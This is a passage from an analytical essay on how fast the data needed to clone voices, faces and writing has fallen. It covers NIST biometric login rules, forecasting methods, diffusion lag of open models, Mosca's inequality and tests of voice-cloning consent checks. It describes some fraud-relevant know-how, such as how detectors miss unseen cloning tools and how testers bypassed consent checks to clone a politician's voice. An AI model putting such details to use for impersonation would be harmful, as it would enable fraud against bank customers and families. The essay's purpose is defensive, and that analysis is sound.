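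NIST now requires face logins to detect presentation attacks, but only recommends that fewer than 7% of fakes get through in testing. An attacker may get many tries, because NIST lets a system with adequate fake detection allow ten failed attempts in a row before it imposes delays, and 100 before it disables the biometric. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of the first ten would succeed about 52% of the time. At the 15% limit in the 2024 draft, the figure would have been 80%.

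Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. FaceTec sells face-checking software, and its response to the 2024 draft, *NIST 800-63-4.2pd*, argues that an attacker who finds a fake that works will keep using it. The success rate in actual attacks could then rise far above the rate in testing. But an attacker gains nothing from repeating a method that the software always catches.

FaceTec therefore asked for a limit of zero. No test can prove that a system meets that limit, since even 100 failed attacks in a row would be consistent with a true success rate of about 3%. The company also pointed out that the 2024 draft required systems to detect fakes during identity proofing but not during login. NIST corrected this for faces in the final version and roughly halved the recommended limit.

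FaceTec also wanted mandatory measures against injected video, but NIST required less. For logins, it recommends that agencies confirm the camera is genuine, for example by using a known camera or signed data from the device. If a central server compares the faces, the agency must authenticate the camera or device first and receive the data over a protected connection.

The rules for identity proofing are stricter, perhaps because a new applicant has no registered device that the agency can rely on. Services must examine pictures and video for signs of forgery and check for virtual cameras, according to NIST's presentation on the final rules, *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* (2025). This applies even when a staff member is watching the applicant on a video call.

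EPIC and the ACLU had warned that such checks would lead to an arms race with generative AI. They cited a 2021 study in which deepfakes got past face recognition systems 85% to 95% of the time, and reports that one government app's check for a live person failed more often on Black and Indigenous faces. Each new check can shut out more legitimate users as well as more attackers. The final rules require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, but set no similar limit on false rejections.

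### Restricted authenticators

NIST also has a category between approval and a ban. A restricted authenticator is a login method with an extra risk of accepting the wrong person, which organisations may use only if they take on additional duties. It resembles the "deprecated" label for ageing encryption algorithms, but asks more of the organisation. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the web version of the final rules, lists four duties:

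1. Offer users at least one unrestricted method that gives the required level of security.
2. Tell users clearly about the risks of the restricted method and the alternatives.
3. Address the additional risks to users and to the services that rely on the login.
4. Write a migration plan for the possibility that the method will stop being acceptable.

The migration plan goes into the organisation's formal statement of its decisions about identity risks. The organisation must also acknowledge that the risks will probably increase over time. It therefore has to prepare for a withdrawal before NIST has decided whether or when it will happen.

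As of the July 2025 rules, the category covers only login codes sent over the public telephone network by text message or voice call. An attacker who transfers the victim's number to another phone can receive these codes, so NIST recommends checking for recent changes of SIM card or phone company. NIST still allows them because some public services need them.

Voice login never went through this stage. The December 2022 draft already included the category, with much the same four duties, so NIST could have tried to apply it to voice then. Agencies that used voice login would have had to write migration plans, with over two years' warning before the ban. The category might have needed adapting, since NIST treats a biometric as one part of a login and not as an authenticator in its own right.

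### Seven years from the first clones to the ban

Voices were first cloned from a few seconds of audio in 2018. When OpenAI previewed its Voice Engine in March 2024, it called for an end to voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information. NIST published a draft without a ban that August, then banned voice comparison in July 2025, 16 months after OpenAI's call.

Seven years overstates the delay, because verification software could still distinguish the 2018 clones from the real speakers. NIST took almost two and a half years to act after the journalists' tests in early 2023. By contrast, it had announced an end date for SHA-1 before anyone had broken the full algorithm.

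Organisations then took time to apply the ban. ATARC's *Implementation Guide* (2026), written by a working group on identity management, came out in July, a year after the ban, and explains how to move from the previous edition of the rules to the new one. Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4* describes it as a roadmap for organisations still preparing to adopt the rules.

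### Telephone calls and banks

The rules may not cover the phone calls that voice login was designed for. NIST applies the final guidelines to online services, and the 2022 draft explicitly excluded people who phone a call centre. The Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board (FRTIB), a federal agency that takes many such calls, asked NIST in 2023 for guidance on identifying callers.

Neustar, which had an interest in selling such services, had made the same complaint when NIST first asked for suggestions in 2020. It argued that callers can often make the same transactions as online users, and that criminals take over many accounts through call centres. If the final rules still leave out phone calls, an agency could follow them fully and keep recognising callers by voice.

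Private companies don't have to follow NIST's guidelines, and many banks adopted voice login anyway. Techdirt's *Banks, ISPs Increasingly Embrace 'Voice Print' Authentication Despite Growing Security Risk* criticised banks and internet providers for adopting it as voice cloning got easier. ABA Banking Journal (2024), a magazine for American bankers, wrote that voice had gained a reputation as "one of the most vulnerable forms of biometric authentication". It also reported that US senators had asked large financial institutions how they planned to deal with cloned voices.

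It is unclear which banks and governments had dropped voice login by the end of 2026. Spending on detection is a poor guide, because companies also check for cloned voices in ordinary scam calls and online meetings. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) reports a forecast of almost 5.5 billion voice detection checks a year by 2028. That shows companies expect many fake voices, but not how many companies still accept a voice as proof of identity.

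### The case for detecting fake voices

Companies that sell voice technology argue that a bank can keep voice login if it adds software to detect clones. Voice login is quick, and customers have nothing to remember or carry. One of these companies, Pindrop, also compares callers with a long list of known fraudsters' voices, but that list is less useful against cloning because a fraudster who uses a clone sounds like the customer.

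Detection software has become quite accurate on standard tests. Modulate's *Deepfake detection API for voice and audio* reports an average equal error rate of 1.1% on a public leaderboard, the best result there, and a verdict within 5 seconds. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real voices wrongly flagged. Modulate (2026) said when it announced the product in March that its lower cost made it practical for companies to monitor entire calls.

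If that rate held in practice, only 1.1% of cloned voices would get past the detector, well below the 7% limit that NIST recommends for fake faces. This is the best argument against treating voices and faces so differently. But the two figures come from different kinds of test, since NIST's limit applies to attacks on the particular system an agency plans to use, while the leaderboard result is an average over collections of recordings.

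A detector's average miss rate can hide a serious weakness. If a detector catches every clone from 99 voice-cloning programs but none from a 100th, it misses only 1% of fakes in a test that covers all the programs equally. But a fraudster who finds the 100th program gets past the detector every time. FaceTec's objection to NIST's limit for faces therefore applies to voices too.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. At an error rate of 1.1%, the detector would catch about 99 of the clones but also flag about 11,000 real customers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged calls would be fraudulent. Raising the threshold would flag fewer customers but miss more clones. The bank could instead ask every flagged caller for another proof of identity, such as approval in its app. That is a reasonable use of a detector, but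 it requires a second login method that works for most customers, and the bank could ask everyone to use that method.

Companies that sell alternatives to voice login have an interest in calling it obsolete. After OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, the head of the identity company Trust Stamp said his company had never offered voice login because AI would probably defeat it, according to Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp face biometrics layer addresses voice vulnerability to deepfakes*. He recommended his company's face check, optionally combined with a check of the customer's device. The device check is the more durable of the two because a fraudster can't copy a key stored in a phone from a recording or photograph of its owner.

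## Estimating how long a data barrier will last

A forecast for a data barrier should give the date when an attacker with a certain amount of source material can make a copy good enough to do harm. Extrapolating a halving time is the obvious method, but it would have failed badly for voices, because the amount of speech needed fell almost all at once and then stopped falling. The cases suggest a slower procedure:

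1. Fix the quality bar: decide whom or what the copy has to fool, and how often.
2. Date the data requirement at that bar, using only results that reach it.
3. Ask whether pooled data of the same kind exist, and whether more of them would reduce the amount needed from the target.
4. Add the diffusion lag, which is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its availability to anyone.
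5. State a range, and say what makes it wide.

### The halving time for voices

In 2017, making a synthetic voice could take about 20 hours of recordings, but by January 2023 VALL-E needed only 3 seconds. The requirement had fallen by a factor of 24,000, or about 14.6 halvings. Over the six years from January 2017, that is a halving time of about five months.

However, 13.8 of those 14.6 halvings had happened by mid-2018, when 5 seconds was enough. The rest of the fall took four and a half years, a halving time of more than six years. Even that small fall may not be real, because Wang, Chen and colleagues say the 2018 systems already produced good results from 3 seconds when the speaker was similar to those in the training data.

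The five-month figure would have misled a forecaster at any point. A forecaster who used it in January 2017 would have expected the 5-second clone in late 2022, more than four years too late. In mid-2018, a forecaster who looked only at the previous year would have found a halving every 26 days and expected attackers to need less than a thousandth of a second of speech by mid-2019.

After 2018 the copies improved while the clip stayed about the same length. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared VALL-E with YourTTS, a downloadable system from 2021, giving each a 3-second clip. Listeners rated how similar the clones were to the target, out of 5:

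| Speech | Audiobooks | Recordings with varied accents |
|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 3.45 | 3.70 |
| VALL-E | 4.38 | 3.81 |
| Real recordings | 4.50 | 4.29 |

On audiobooks, VALL-E closed almost 90% of the gap between YourTTS and real speech. On the other recordings it closed only about a sixth of the gap, though YourTTS had an advantage there because its training data included most of those speakers. A chart of the seconds of audio needed would show no difference between the two systems.

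### The same decline at a fixed quality bar

To measure a decline properly, a forecaster needs to know how much source material each system takes to reach the same quality. Studies rarely report this, but a forecaster can estimate it from one test in the VALL-E paper. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave both systems clips of 3, 5 and 10 seconds from 11 people whose voices were not in either system's training data, then scored the clones with verification software.

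VALL-E scored 0.389 with a 3-second clip. YourTTS scored 0.331 with 3 seconds and only 0.344 with 10, so it needed more than 10 seconds to reach 0.389. If its score had kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of the clip's length, it would have needed about 11 minutes. The clip length needed to score 0.389 therefore fell by a factor of at least 3.3 between 2021 and January 2023, and perhaps by about 200.

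The test had only 11 speakers, so the larger figure is little more than a guess. VALL-E's score dropped slightly between 3 and 5 seconds, which suggests that the noise in the test is nearly as large as the gain YourTTS made from longer clips. The target score was also low compared with the 0.528 that real recordings scored. Still, the calculation shows how the amount of audio needed to reach a fixed score can fall a long way while every new system is advertised with the same 3-second clip.

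The estimated date a barrier fell depends much more on the standard for success than on any detail of the calculation. If a cloned voice only has to be recognisable, the data barrier to voice cloning fell in mid-2018. If listeners must rate the clone nearly as similar to the target as a real recording, the barrier fell in January 2023 for people who sound like audiobook readers, and later for people with accents that are rare in the training data.

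### Smooth trends, steps and floors

A halving time describes a data requirement that falls gradually through many small improvements. A requirement can also drop in one step, when a new method replaces most of the source material, and then stay near the minimum of one sample.

| Case | What happened | What was left to forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | One large step in 2018, then a floor of a few seconds | Quality of the copies |
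| Face | Separate steps to one photograph, from 2018 for swaps in stills to about 2024 for new scenes | Quality and speed |
| Writing | No clear step by late 2026, and more text still helps | Whether a step will come |
| Biology models | Too few measurements to show a trend | How much withheld data would restore an ability |
| WEP | A first attack in 2001, a tenfold step in 2007, then slow progress | Very little, since the attack already took a minute |
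| SHA-1 | Steadily cheaper computing, with steps from better attacks | When an attacker could afford a collision |
| RSA and elliptic curves | Slow growth in factoring records, then unexpected discoveries | How soon attackers could use such a discovery |

The table omits biometric login because it had no separate data barrier. It relied on voices and faces, so its security depended on whether the data barriers for those held.

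In these cases, only the price of computing fell fairly smoothly, and the 2012 forecast for SHA-1 extrapolated that price. Even trends that look smooth can consist of steps. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the computing needed for image recognition fell when researchers introduced separate innovations, such as a new way of connecting a network's layers, rather than halving steadily every nine months. An average works tolerably well when a field has had many such innovations, but for voices, one change accounted for about 95% of the halvings.

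Where a step seems likely, it makes more sense to estimate the chance of one each year. If that chance is p, the probability that the step has happened within t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t. At 10% a year, this probability reaches 50% after 6.6 years and 90% after about 22. The long tail is realistic, because some barriers may never fall. A forecaster who gives only the 6.6-year median leaves out the 10% chance that the barrier falls in the first year.

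Choosing p takes judgement, but some evidence can inform it. For voices, the model shared by 108 speakers in 2017 needed only a sixtieth as much speech from each, which suggested that other people's recordings could replace most of the target's. A forecaster could then have asked what would happen with thousands of speakers. Researchers can test any barrier in the same way by enlarging the pooled data, keeping the source material fixed and checking whether the copies improve. When Zakharov and colleagues did roughly this for faces, a larger pool helped far more than extra pictures of the target.

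The test cannot reveal a method that nobody has thought of yet. The weaknesses in cryptography that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 were of this kind, so p should never be zero.

### How long a capability takes to spread

Attackers do not immediately gain a capability when a demonstration of it is published. Pilz and colleagues model three groups of developers, with large, medium and small budgets. The cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling, and each group gains the capability once it can afford it. They do not say how many months the critical period before a capability spreads will last.

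The model implies a simple formula for the lag between two groups:

lag = halving time of the cost · log2(larger budget / smaller budget)

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues, so the cost halved about every 6.3 months. At this rate, a group with a quarter of the leader's budget would wait about a year to afford the same result, and one with a hundredth would wait about three and a half years.

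Two examples from voice cloning give lags of about a year:

| Capability | First demonstration | Comparable open system | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable clone from about 5 seconds | June 2018 | June 2019 | 12 months |
| Clone that listeners rate close to a real recording, from 3 seconds | January 2023 | March 2024 | 14 months |

One master's student at the University of Liège built the 2019 system (Jemine, 2019, *Real-Time Voice Cloning*). It reproduced the method of Jia and colleagues, and Synced's *Clone a Voice in Five Seconds With This AI Toolbox* (2019) reported that anyone could use it.

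Microsoft did not release VALL-E, but Peng, Huang and colleagues (2024) published the code and parameters of *VoiceCraft*, which also works from about 3 seconds of speech. Listeners rated its similarity to the target speaker at 4.34 out of 5, against 4.44 for real recordings and 4.07 for the researchers' reconstruction of VALL-E. They trained that reconstruction on 9,000 hours of speech instead of the original 60,000, so Microsoft's model may have been better than the comparison suggests.

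The lag also depends on how quality is judged. XTTS v2, which the company Coqui put online in 2023, sounded slightly more natural than the rebuilt VALL-E (3.96 against 3.86) but much less like the target speaker (3.44 against 4.07), so the lag for natural-sounding speech was less than a year.

Cost probably explains little of either lag. Peng and colleagues trained VoiceCraft in about two weeks on four graphics cards, while Microsoft had used 16 older ones for VALL-E. The formula gives a lag of about a year for a fourfold difference in budget. That matches the actual delay, but it is probably a coincidence, because many university groups can get 16 graphics cards. The delay was more likely the time it took someone to decide to build such a system, do the work and publish it. Coding agents reduce that work, as they did for the factoring records of September 2026, so an estimate of a year may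 now be too long.

Developers can also remove the lag altogether by publishing a model's parameters. Pilz and colleagues note in the longer version of their paper that this spreads the model's capabilities immediately and irreversibly. The developers of PilotTTS and ZONOS3-Mini published the parameters of their voice models, and the Arc Institute published those of Evo 2. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices, notes that open models have made state-of-the-art quality available on people's own computers.

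A performance ceiling has a similar effect in the model of Pilz and colleagues. Once the leaders get close to the best possible result, they can't improve much more, and the others catch up. For voice cloning, the ceiling is a copy that listeners can't distinguish from the real person. This may be another reason open voice models no longer trail far behind.

### Recent estimates of the lag for language models

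Language models matter most for imitating someone's writing, and researchers have measured more carefully how far open-weight language models lag behind closed ones, which are available only through their developer's service. They measure the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
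| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Models that run on one gaming graphics card, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the figures for cybersecurity and furniture assembly. It also lists an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of about three months for general capability.

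The figures for public and private tests come from *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, which found that the lag was almost twice as long when the questions were secret. Developers can tune a model to questions that are available online, which makes it look more capable than it is. An attacker needs a model that works on a new target, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

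The lag can change quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI calls the lag preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards.

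An attacker also needs hardware that can run the model. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to particular tests.

For most of the misuses discussed here, hardware adds little further delay. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of harmful campaign, including fraud with cloned voices. He based each estimate on a real case, measured how much computing each piece of text, audio or imagery took, and varied uncertain details such as the length of a voice message. For every campaign, a single older data-centre card or a high-end Apple computer could cover much of the estimated range. Ten of those cards, which cost a few thousand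 dollars second-hand, would exceed the highest estimates.

Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, an assumption he says nobody has fully proved. But his other results suggest that any shortfall won't last long, because the size needed for a given test score fell about tenfold in a year among more than 5,000 open language models.

These figures suggest adding no time for a new voice model that its developer releases, and about a year for one its developer keeps private. For a language model, 4 to 10 months is reasonable, or up to a year if the attacker has to run the model at home.

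### Whether general data efficiency predicts the decline

The rate at which AI systems in general come to need less data is a poor guide to how long a particular barrier will last, because it varies widely by task. The best-known rates come from Dorner, who found that programs learning by trial and error needed half as many samples every 4 to 24 months. The five-month figure for voices lies within this range, but so would almost any other result. Over five years, a halving every 4 months would turn 20 hours of speech into about 2 seconds, while a halving every 24 months would leave it at about three and a half hours.

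Research on data efficiency also usually counts all the data a model learns from. For a cloning system, this is mostly pooled data, with a much smaller amount from the target. In voice cloning, the pool grew to millions of hours while the amount needed from the target fell. Anyone who measured total data would have concluded that voice cloning was becoming less data-efficient, while almost everyone was losing the protection of the old barrier.

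VoiceCraft is a smaller-scale example of the difference. Peng and colleagues trained it on the same 9,000 hours of speech as their rebuilt VALL-E, and it copied voices more closely. This made better use of the training data, but the system still needed about 3 seconds of the target's speech. The improvement mainly helps people who want to build a cloning system and can't collect 60,000 hours of speech, so it shortens the diffusion lag.

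Compute efficiency is a separate measure of how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing or money spent on it. Puri's tenfold reduction in model size makes a model cheaper to run, but the smaller model may have learned from more data rather than less. Epoch AI estimates that training data per parameter in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models use about 20 times as much data per parameter as a well-known 2022 study recommended for the best use of training compute. Developers accept this because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run.

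Developers can also use more computing power to make up for a shortage of data. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments on training with limited text, researchers reduced the text needed by factors of 5.17 and 12.9, but they treated computing power as plentiful. An attacker with little data and a small budget could not use such methods until computing became cheaper. A forecast that combines data efficiency and computing efficiency into one measure would miss this delay.

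General data efficiency is most relevant where developers have excluded an entire category of data from training, as with biology models. The filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted training on about 300 million tokens of the excluded material. If the two factors above applied to that training, the models would resist only about 58 million or 23 million tokens. The factors may well not apply, because they come from models trained from scratch, and an attacker would start with a model that has already learned a lot. Even so, the barrier here is the attacker's need for the missing data, which a better learning method could reduce.

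Developers have a growing reason to find ways to train models on less data. Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that high-quality training text could run out by 2026 if use continued to grow. While text was plentiful, collecting more of it was usually the easiest way to improve a model, so past rates of progress may underestimate what researchers can achieve when they have to use less.

### The objection that the cases were chosen because they fell

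Voice and face are the obvious examples of data barriers that fell because news outlets covered them. Hardly anyone writes about a barrier that held. A forecaster who learns only from barriers that fell will expect the others to fall sooner than they do.

Writing and biology are useful checks because neither barrier had fallen to a single sample by late 2026. So the barrier fell this way in two of the four cases. Even if the four had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. They were not chosen at random, so the count is even weaker evidence.

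The two checks are more useful for testing the procedure. The case of writing shows a weakness in the question about pooled data. In January 2026, most of the models that Gupta and Ishihara tested almost never passed as the person who wrote a few product reviews. A forecaster who asked only whether a large pool of data existed would have expected models to imitate people's writing before their voices, because language models learn from more data than almost any other kind of model.

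Two further factors explain the difference. First, a short sample of writing reveals far less about the target than a short sample of speech. Second, the pool can supply some things the sample lacks, such as mouth movements, but not others, such as shared memories.

With these additions, the procedure separates the cases correctly. But the additions came from looking at those same cases, so this is weaker support than it seems. A fair test would be to apply the revised procedure to barriers whose outcome is still unknown.

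The check from biology is harder to interpret. Data from other organisms did not make up for the viruses left out of Evo 2's training data, which supports the idea that a barrier holds when the pool contains nothing close enough to the target. But this barrier holds partly because developers chose to leave the data out. Another developer could include it, and further training has already restored part of the ability.

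The evidence is also recent. Evo 2 dates from 2025, so its data exclusion has had less than two years to fail. In 2017, the need for hours of recordings had already lasted much longer, yet it disappeared within about a year. A barrier that still holds gives only a minimum for how long such barriers last, and treating it as permanent would be as misleading as leaving it out.

Selection can also make the measured decline too fast. People start to collect figures for a requirement after a striking result, so the series often begins just before a large drop and ends just after it. This is one reason the contest for training on 100 million tokens gave a halving time of only 34 days. Averaging published halving times would not remove this bias, however many were included, because they share it.

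### A range for imitating someone's writing

Writing is the case where a forecast is still useful, and the forecast depends heavily on how good the text has to be. The barrier has probably gone for a two-line request to pay an invoice.

A more demanding bar is for a program to pass an authorship test at least half the time, given about 2,000 words of someone's writing and without copying whole sentences. In the tests of January 2026, only Gemini 3 Pro came anywhere near it, largely by copying. The enormous pool of text suggests that a step is possible, but it may be slow to come because a short sample contains little information.

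A 10% to 40% chance each year that someone demonstrates the capability seems defensible, though this range is a judgement. Counting from December 2026, the cumulative probability would reach 50% in early 2028 at the higher rate and in mid-2033 at the lower one. Adding 4 to 10 months for open-weight models to catch up gives a range from the second half of 2028 to the first half of 2034.

Most of the range's width comes from not knowing the annual chance. The diffusion lag contributes only half a year, so better measurements of it would hardly narrow the range. Repeating the January 2026 test on each new generation of models would help much more. If the pass rate without copying rose steadily, the forecaster could extrapolate it. If it stayed near zero, the lower annual chance would look more plausible.

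The procedure can't estimate when an AI copy of a person will be able to fool a close friend through a long conversation, because the copy lacks data about the experiences the two friends share. This barrier falls when an attacker gets into the target's messages, which depends on account security rather than on how efficiently models learn.

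## Scheduling safeguards before a barrier fails

A forecast helps only if it leaves time to act, and replacing a login system or changing a family's habits can take years. Cryptographers plan for this with Mosca's inequality, which compares the time needed to replace a protection with the time before it fails. Protections that rely on voices and faces had no time left by 2026, but checks on writing style and controls on biology data probably still have some.

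### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations should replace their encryption before anyone builds a large quantum computer, and earlier still if their data must stay secret for a long time. His rule uses three periods:

- x is how long something must stay protected.
- y is how long the replacement takes.
- z is how long the present protection will last.

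If x + y is greater than z, it is already too late to protect everything. An organisation keeps using the old protection until the replacement is complete, y years from now, and whatever it protects on the last day must stay safe for another x years. In the earlier hospital example, x was 20 years, y was 9 and z was 10. Attackers could therefore read a file 19 years too soon if it was sent just before the replacement was complete.

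A voice login only has to be secure during the call, so x, the time its protection must last afterwards, is zero. A bank is therefore too late only if the time it needs to replace the login (y) exceeds the time left before the login fails (z). Suppose the bank needs three years to choose another method, connect it to its phone system and enrol customers, some of whom rarely call. Researchers first cloned voices from five seconds of speech in June 2018, and a journalist used an AI-generated voice to get into his own bank account in February 2023. Counting that break-in as the failure, z was about four years and eight months in June 2018, so the bank could have waited until early 2020 to start. If it started only when OpenAI called for an end to voice login in March 2024, it would finish in March 2027, four years after the break-in.

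A child's photographs are a harder case. Suppose that in December 2016 the parents of a five-year-old want every picture they post to be safe from misuse for ten years (x), by which time the child will look different. They also need a year (y) to persuade relatives to stop posting. By early 2024, image generators could put a person into a new scene from one photograph, so z was about seven years. The sum x + y is 11, four years more than z. Since x alone exceeds z, the parents would have been too late to protect recent pictures even if everyone had stopped posting that day. A family with dozens of pictures online had less time, because people were sharing models trained on as few as 20 pictures before then.

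For a picture posted in December 2026, z is zero, so the inequality holds no matter how short x is. The parents can still post less, but the child needs some other safeguard.

Both examples use hindsight for z. Mosca gave his own estimate as a chance of breaking 2,048-bit RSA by a certain date, and a planner can do the same for a data barrier. For example, a company might screen emails by checking whether they match the supposed sender's usual style. The range suggested above for imitating someone's writing from a short sample was a 10% to 40% chance each year. If the company needs three years to replace the check, and attackers get the capability about half a year after its first demonstration, the check has a 23% to 72% chance of failing before the replacement is ready. Even the lower figure is a good reason to start now, unless the company already has another check on payments.

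### Status labels for AI safeguards

NIST's labels for ageing algorithms could also apply to safeguards that depend on source material being scarce. The table extends the approach NIST used to retire SHA-1, and no standards body appears to have proposed this use.

| Label | What it would mean | Evidence that would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Organisations may rely on the safeguard for a stated purpose | No known system reaches the quality bar with the material a typical target has online |
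| Deprecated | Existing users may keep it if they accept the risk and plan a replacement, but new services may not adopt it | Copies improve sharply as researchers enlarge the pooled data, or a private model reaches the bar |
| Disallowed | Nobody may rely on it for that purpose | An independent tester defeats a working system with a tool that anyone can get |
| Legacy use | It may support only records made before the barrier fell | The safeguard is disallowed, and a secure record shows when the material was made |

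Legacy use would let a bank defend a 2015 transaction with a recording of the customer's call, because in 2015 nobody could clone an ordinary customer's voice from a few seconds of speech. The bank would need to prove the recording's date, since a fraudster could make a clone today and claim it was old. NIST's 2024 draft addresses the same problem for backdated signatures.

The schedule includes the pooled-data trigger because a demonstration may come too late. VALL-E produced close copies of voices in January 2023, and a journalist got past a bank's voice check the next month. A regulator that waited for VALL-E before deprecating voice login would have given banks about a month's warning. But Jia and colleagues had shown in 2018 that voice clones improved when the encoder was trained on more strangers' voices, with no more speech from the target. Deprecating voice login then would have given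 banks more than four years.

The early trigger can also raise false alarms. It might have done so for writing, where the barrier held even though an enormous amount of text was available. Deprecation suits uncertain evidence because it lets organisations keep a safeguard while they prepare to replace it, although they may prepare unnecessarily if the barrier holds.

Labeling each use separately would further reduce the burden. A regulator could disallow voice matching for transfers but only deprecate it for calls about branch hours, where an impostor gains almost nothing.

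Who could assign the labels depends on the safeguard. NIST can assign them for federal logins, but private banks would need a rule from their own regulators. An industry can also set its own dates, as the payment card industry did for WEP. Leaving the decision to each bank would work less well, because the bank pays for the replacement while its customers may bear part of the fraud losses.

Whoever decides on safeguards needs to review the evidence often. The EU's AI Office will review its code of practice on marking AI-generated content at least every two years, according to the European Commission. This is a useful precedent for scheduled reviews, but open-weight language models have recently caught up with closed ones in 4 to 10 months. A capability could appear and spread between two reviews, so decision-makers should be able to change safeguards at any time in response to new evidence.

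### Which safeguards depend on scarcity

A falling data barrier weakens only the safeguards that assume an attacker lacks source material.

| Safeguard | Depends on scarce source material? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length for voice samples | Yes | Every cloning tool enforcing it |
| Advice to post less | Yes | Friends, employers and schools posting less too |
| Calling back on a known number | No | The attacker not controlling that number |
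| Cryptographic login | No | The key staying on the user's device |
| Consent checks | Only if a recording counts as proof | Attackers having no tool without such a check |
| Provenance marks | No | Developers adding them and attackers failing to remove them |
| Legal liability | No | Someone identifying the person or company responsible |

A minimum sample length for voice cloning fails as a safeguard as soon as one tool accepts a short clip. An attacker can use that tool directly, or use it to generate ten minutes of speech to meet a stricter service's minimum. Advice to post less also fails once a single picture or voicemail greeting is enough to imitate someone.

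Calling back on a known number works against even a perfect voice clone. If a caller who sounds like the chief executive orders a transfer, the employee can hang up, dial the number in the company directory and reach the real executive. But people have to follow this rule under pressure, and a parent frightened by a call in their child's voice may not.

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell sort safeguards by when they act. Some restrict access to a capability, some limit the damage when a person misuses it, and others punish offenders or help victims afterwards. Anderljung and Hazell prefer the second and third kinds where these work well enough, because restricting a capability usually blocks good uses too. They consider restrictions most justified when the harm is severe, other measures are weak, and the restrictions can target misuse narrowly.

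These criteria suggest treating voice cloning and biology differently. Calling back to confirm a money transfer can stop fraud without limiting anyone's access to voice cloning. An engineered virus could do far more damage, and no check after its release would be as effective as a call-back is against fraud. Controls on hazardous biological data may therefore be justified even if they hinder research and last only a few years.

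### Tests of consent checks

Several groups have tested whether voice-cloning companies confirm that speakers have agreed to have their voices cloned. The news outlet Proof tested eight services in 2024 and found that most made little or no attempt to check, according to letters from Senator Margaret Hassan published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found in March 2025 that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami gives the results for each:

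| Company | What the user had to do | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | Tick a box stating that the speaker had agreed | No real obstacle |
| Resemble AI | Record the speaker in real time | Testers played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | Record a specific consent statement | Hard to fake without a clone from another service |

Descript's check was the best of the six, but it also depended on source recordings being scarce. It required a recording that an attacker was unlikely to find online but could generate with another company's voice-cloning tool. An attacker who had already cloned the voice that way would have little need for a second clone, so the check mainly diverted attackers to other services.

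Most of the companies also knew little about their users. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address, the journalist Thomas Claburn reported. According to Hassan's letters, Consumer Reports thought companies should, at a bare minimum, have a way to confirm consent and do more to check customers' identities. An identity check does not depend on data being scarce, and it can help police find a fraudster afterwards.

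Later testing suggests that at least one company had improved little. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July, describes tests of Speechify, which accepted voice samples of 5 to 60 seconds. By then the service showed users a script to read aloud, but it accepted recordings of any other words. Users could also skip the script by uploading a file. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to repeat the message of a fraudulent robocall from the 2024 New Hampshire primary.

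The complaint is an advocacy group's case against Speechify and does not include the company's answer. But a regulator could repeat the tests in an afternoon. A stronger check would require the user to read a random sentence aloud, confirm that they said it, and compare their voice with the one in the sample. Even this would not stop someone who clones a voice in real time or runs a downloaded model.

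Outsiders can't easily tell how well the companies' other defences work. ElevenLabs bars users from cloning voices on its "no-go" list, such as those of certain public figures. In April 2026, Hassan asked the company how many attempts it had detected and what share it had stopped.

### Making a model unable to copy a voice

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, tried to remove a model's ability to copy particular people. They call this speaker identity unlearning. They used VoiceBox, a zero-shot cloning model, which they trained on 50,000 hours of English speech, and chose ten speakers for it to forget. Their best method works as follows:

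1. The original model reads a sentence without a voice sample, which makes it produce a random voice.
2. A copy of the model receives the same sentence and a clip of a protected speaker, and learns to produce the random-voice version instead.
3. The copy also continues its ordinary training on other speakers, so that it can still clone them.

The random voices are important. If the model simply raised a protected speaker's pitch, an attacker could lower it again. This table gives the automatic similarity scores:

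| Model | Ten protected speakers | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Trained again without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| After unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |

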